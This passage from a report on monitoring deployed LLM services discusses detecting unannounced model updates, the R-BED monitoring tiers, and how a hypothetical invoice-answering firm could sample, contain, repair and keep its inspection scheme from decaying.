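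Direct evidence of unannounced changes is patchy. The best-known figure comes from a study in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran as written fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. The study compared two explicitly different versions, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, although *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) says the fall happened without any version change. The fall is therefore a good reason to test a new version, but it is not an example of a silent update.

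*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a more direct case, from an experiment measuring how strongly an AI evaluator shapes the preferences of an agent that adapts to it. With a date-stamped version of GPT-4o, the experiment found a strong effect in eight runs in May 2026 and none in eight runs in June. The paper calls an unannounced update the only plausible explanation. That may be right, but a broken test could also produce an effect of exactly zero in all eight June runs, and nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the model was updated.

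Chauvin and colleagues have the most systematic data. They sent the single letter "x" to 189 model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months and asked for one token (a word or part of a word) in return. Each service also returned the probabilities of several possible tokens, which shift when almost anything about the model changes. The researchers compared each service's average probabilities from one day to the next and flagged only shifts far outside its usual variation.

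They found 37 suspected changes in the equivalent of watching one service for 42.8 years, or 0.86 per service per year. At that rate, a customer of one service would encounter a change about every 14 months. Fireworks services averaged 2.2 suspected changes a year each, while 19 OpenAI services showed none in a combined 6.9 years. By the rule of three, the OpenAI record is still compatible with a rate of up to about 0.43 changes per service per year. Thirty-four of the 37 suspected changes affected models whose weights are public, which customers might expect to stay the same. No provider confirmed a specific change, but Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

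A firm can use the method to decide when to inspect, but the method cannot show whether a change is an improvement or a decline. Hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 or $332 for the two older methods in the study. If the invoice firm held an extra $600 inspection after each alert, it would spend about $500 a year on these inspections at the average rate of change.

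Only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, reported the probabilities. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the answers. It uses prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely, so that a tiny change in the model can change which one it produces. The researchers find these prompts by sending random ones three times each, with the randomness setting at its minimum, and keeping those that get more than one answer. They tested the method on 131 services, and it costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that rely only on answers.

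*You've Changed* (2025) describes a test that compares samples of ordinary generated text, and suggests that developers could share the testing through community-run observatories. Shared testing would suit low-criticality roles, where no single customer has much reason to pay for monitoring.

Graded samples can catch problems that these detectors miss. If a fault affects only 0.8% of requests, as Anthropic's routing bug did at first, an hourly probe would encounter it about once every five days and probably not register a change. A detector also won't register a change when the model stays the same but the right answers change, as they do after a new tax rule.

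### Default intervals in R-BED

Few published frameworks suggest actual intervals. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a framework for deciding whether an AI system may stay in service, sorts the ways a system could do harm into four monitoring tiers. The tier depends on how severe the harm would be, how many people or decisions it could affect, how well the controls have been tested, how current the evidence is, and how quickly anyone would notice.

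| Tier | Check of signals | Human review | Retest of controls | Longest authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Daily | Weekly | Monthly | 90 days |
| T2 | Daily | Monthly | Quarterly | 180 days |
| T3 | Weekly | Quarterly | Twice a year | 365 days |
| T4 | Monthly | Yearly | Yearly | 365 days |

Srivastava calls these intervals illustrative defaults and says each organisation should set and justify its own. He also says that nobody has tested whether the tiers prevent more harm than other ways of dividing the effort. The framework's worked example, an agent that issues refunds, is hypothetical.

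The invoice assistant would probably belong in T4, or in T3 if its controls were weak, because a single error does little harm. Under T4, a shared fault could run for a month before anyone checked and for three more days before the repair, causing about 16,500 errors. The speed of detection affects the tier only when the consequences are more serious, so the rules can overlook a role whose main danger is the accumulation of small errors. Srivastava separately requires evidence that each monitor detects a problem before the harm sets in. A firm that followed this requirement would check the assistant weekly, whatever its tier.

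R-BED also has a table for deciding how a change affects existing evidence. If a test result depends critically on the model, a major model change invalidates it, a minor one calls for a retest, and a patch calls for confirmation that the result still holds. If the dependence is weaker, a patch has no effect. This saves work, but Anthropic's instruction to keep answers short shows that the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Srivastava acknowledges that the table also ignores the cumulative effect of many patches. The invoice firm can address both problems by inspecting after every prompt change and continuing its weekly sample.

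Coleman and Pencina (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, suggest repeating the original tests on certain medical AI devices at growing intervals as long as the devices stay stable. They also suggest comparing results between hospitals that use the same device. Lengthening the interval after good results is reasonable for a yearly review of the assistant's permissions and paperwork, but it would be a mistake for the weekly sample. The firm chose a week because of how fast errors accumulate, and a good record doesn't slow that down.

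### From the alarm to the repair

Most alarms will be false. Over ten years of weekly inspections, the invoice firm would have about six false alarms and one real shared fault. After each alarm, clerks should grade a second sample of 300 replies the same day, for $600. A system with a shared fault will almost always reach eight errors again, which a normal system will very rarely do.

Containment should start before that result arrives, as long as it is cheap. The owner can stop all updates and check what the wrong replies have in common. Suppose they all concern short payments, about 600 queries a day. Having clerks answer these by hand would cost $2,400 a day, more than the $1,600 that the fault costs. Putting them in a queue, with a note telling suppliers to expect an answer within three days, costs almost nothing. Clerks would need to answer only the urgent ones. Once the queries are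 queued, few new errors count toward the limit, and the engineers have more time.

The next step is to check the other deployments for the same fault. In *Failure-Dependent Test, Repair, and Shutdown Strategies*, Uryasev and Samanta (1996) propose that when one of several redundant reactor components fails, the others be tested immediately, to shorten the time that a common-cause failure affects several of them. Similarly, if inspectors find a deficiency in one component when the NRC assesses an incident, its analysts also raise the estimated probability of a common-cause failure, because the same deficiency could have affected every redundant component in the system. At the invoice firm, an office that discovers a wrong tax rate should report it the same day, so that inspectors can sample the other nine offices that use the table.

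Engineers usually repair the system by restoring the last version that worked, which they can do before they understand the fault. Clerks then send corrections, starting with the suppliers who are about to act on a wrong answer.

Finding the cause can take much longer. Anthropic needed over a week to trace its memory bug, partly because two unrelated experiments hid it from the company's staff. In Srivastava's sequence, the team discovers, reproduces, contains and fixes a failure, then verifies the fix and learns from it. The invoice firm should contain a fault before trying to reproduce it, because a week of searching would use up 3,500 of its 5,000 errors. It must know the cause before it reinstalls the update. It should also find out why its tests missed the fault and change at least one of them, as Srivastava requires.

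After the repair, inspectors draw a new sample from replies sent since then. A partial repair that left 3% of the answers wrong would pass the 300-item check about a third of the time, but would pass three in a row only about 3% of the time. The firm should therefore hold three inspections over the next few days before returning to its weekly routine.

The incident may also show that the role was in the wrong class. If a supplier stopped delivering because of the errors, or a department had been using the replies as evidence in a dispute, the firm's estimate of the harm was too low. It should then reconsider the classification, as nuclear operators do, without waiting for the next scheduled review. A shared fault that causes more than 5,000 errors despite a working inspection scheme is another reason to reconsider, because it means the firm can't correct faults as quickly as it assumed.

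### How an inspection scheme decays

Successful inspections produce long runs of uneventful results and a few false alarms, so the people involved gradually lose interest. The scheme can then stop working while its reports still look normal.

One sign is that the alarm threshold rises after an alarm. Someone spends two days looking for a fault that isn't there, and proposes to wait for ten errors next time, then 12. Each step seems small, but together they make the inspection much weaker:

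| Alarm at | Chance of detecting a shared fault in 300 replies |
|---|---|
| 8 errors | 98% |
| 10 errors | 93% |
| 12 errors | 82% |
| 15 errors | 54% |

A firm may have good reasons to change its threshold, but it should first calculate the effect and have someone other than the assistant's owner approve the change. Grading a second sample is usually a better way to handle false alarms than changing the threshold.

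Another sign is skipped samples. Missing one week extends the longest time a shared fault can last from ten days to 17. The missed weeks are unlikely to be random, since clerks skip inspections when they are busy, and they may be busy because a new rule or group of suppliers has brought in unfamiliar queries. Srivastava wants organisations to list the checks they lack the resources to do instead of moving them to a lower tier. The invoice firm can likewise record each missed inspection, so that nobody later counts that week as clean.

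The last sign is that nobody can do the work by hand any more. Clerks who have not answered a supplier for two years may not know why a payment was short, and may start to judge the assistant's replies by how closely they resemble its earlier ones. If they do, they will miss any mistake the assistant makes consistently. The firm can check by asking each grader to answer five of the sampled queries from the payment records, without seeing the assistant's replies. If the graders can't do it, the firm should retrain them before relying on another sample they mark as free of errors.

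A drill can test the whole chain. Without telling the graders, the firm adds 12 altered replies to one weekly sample, which brings the expected number of errors to the 15 that a shared fault would produce. It then times how long the alarm takes to reach the owner and the owner takes to show that the assistant can be switched off. If that takes four days because the owner was on holiday and the deputy had no password, weekly inspection is too infrequent, and the firm has to inspect more often or give the deputy access.
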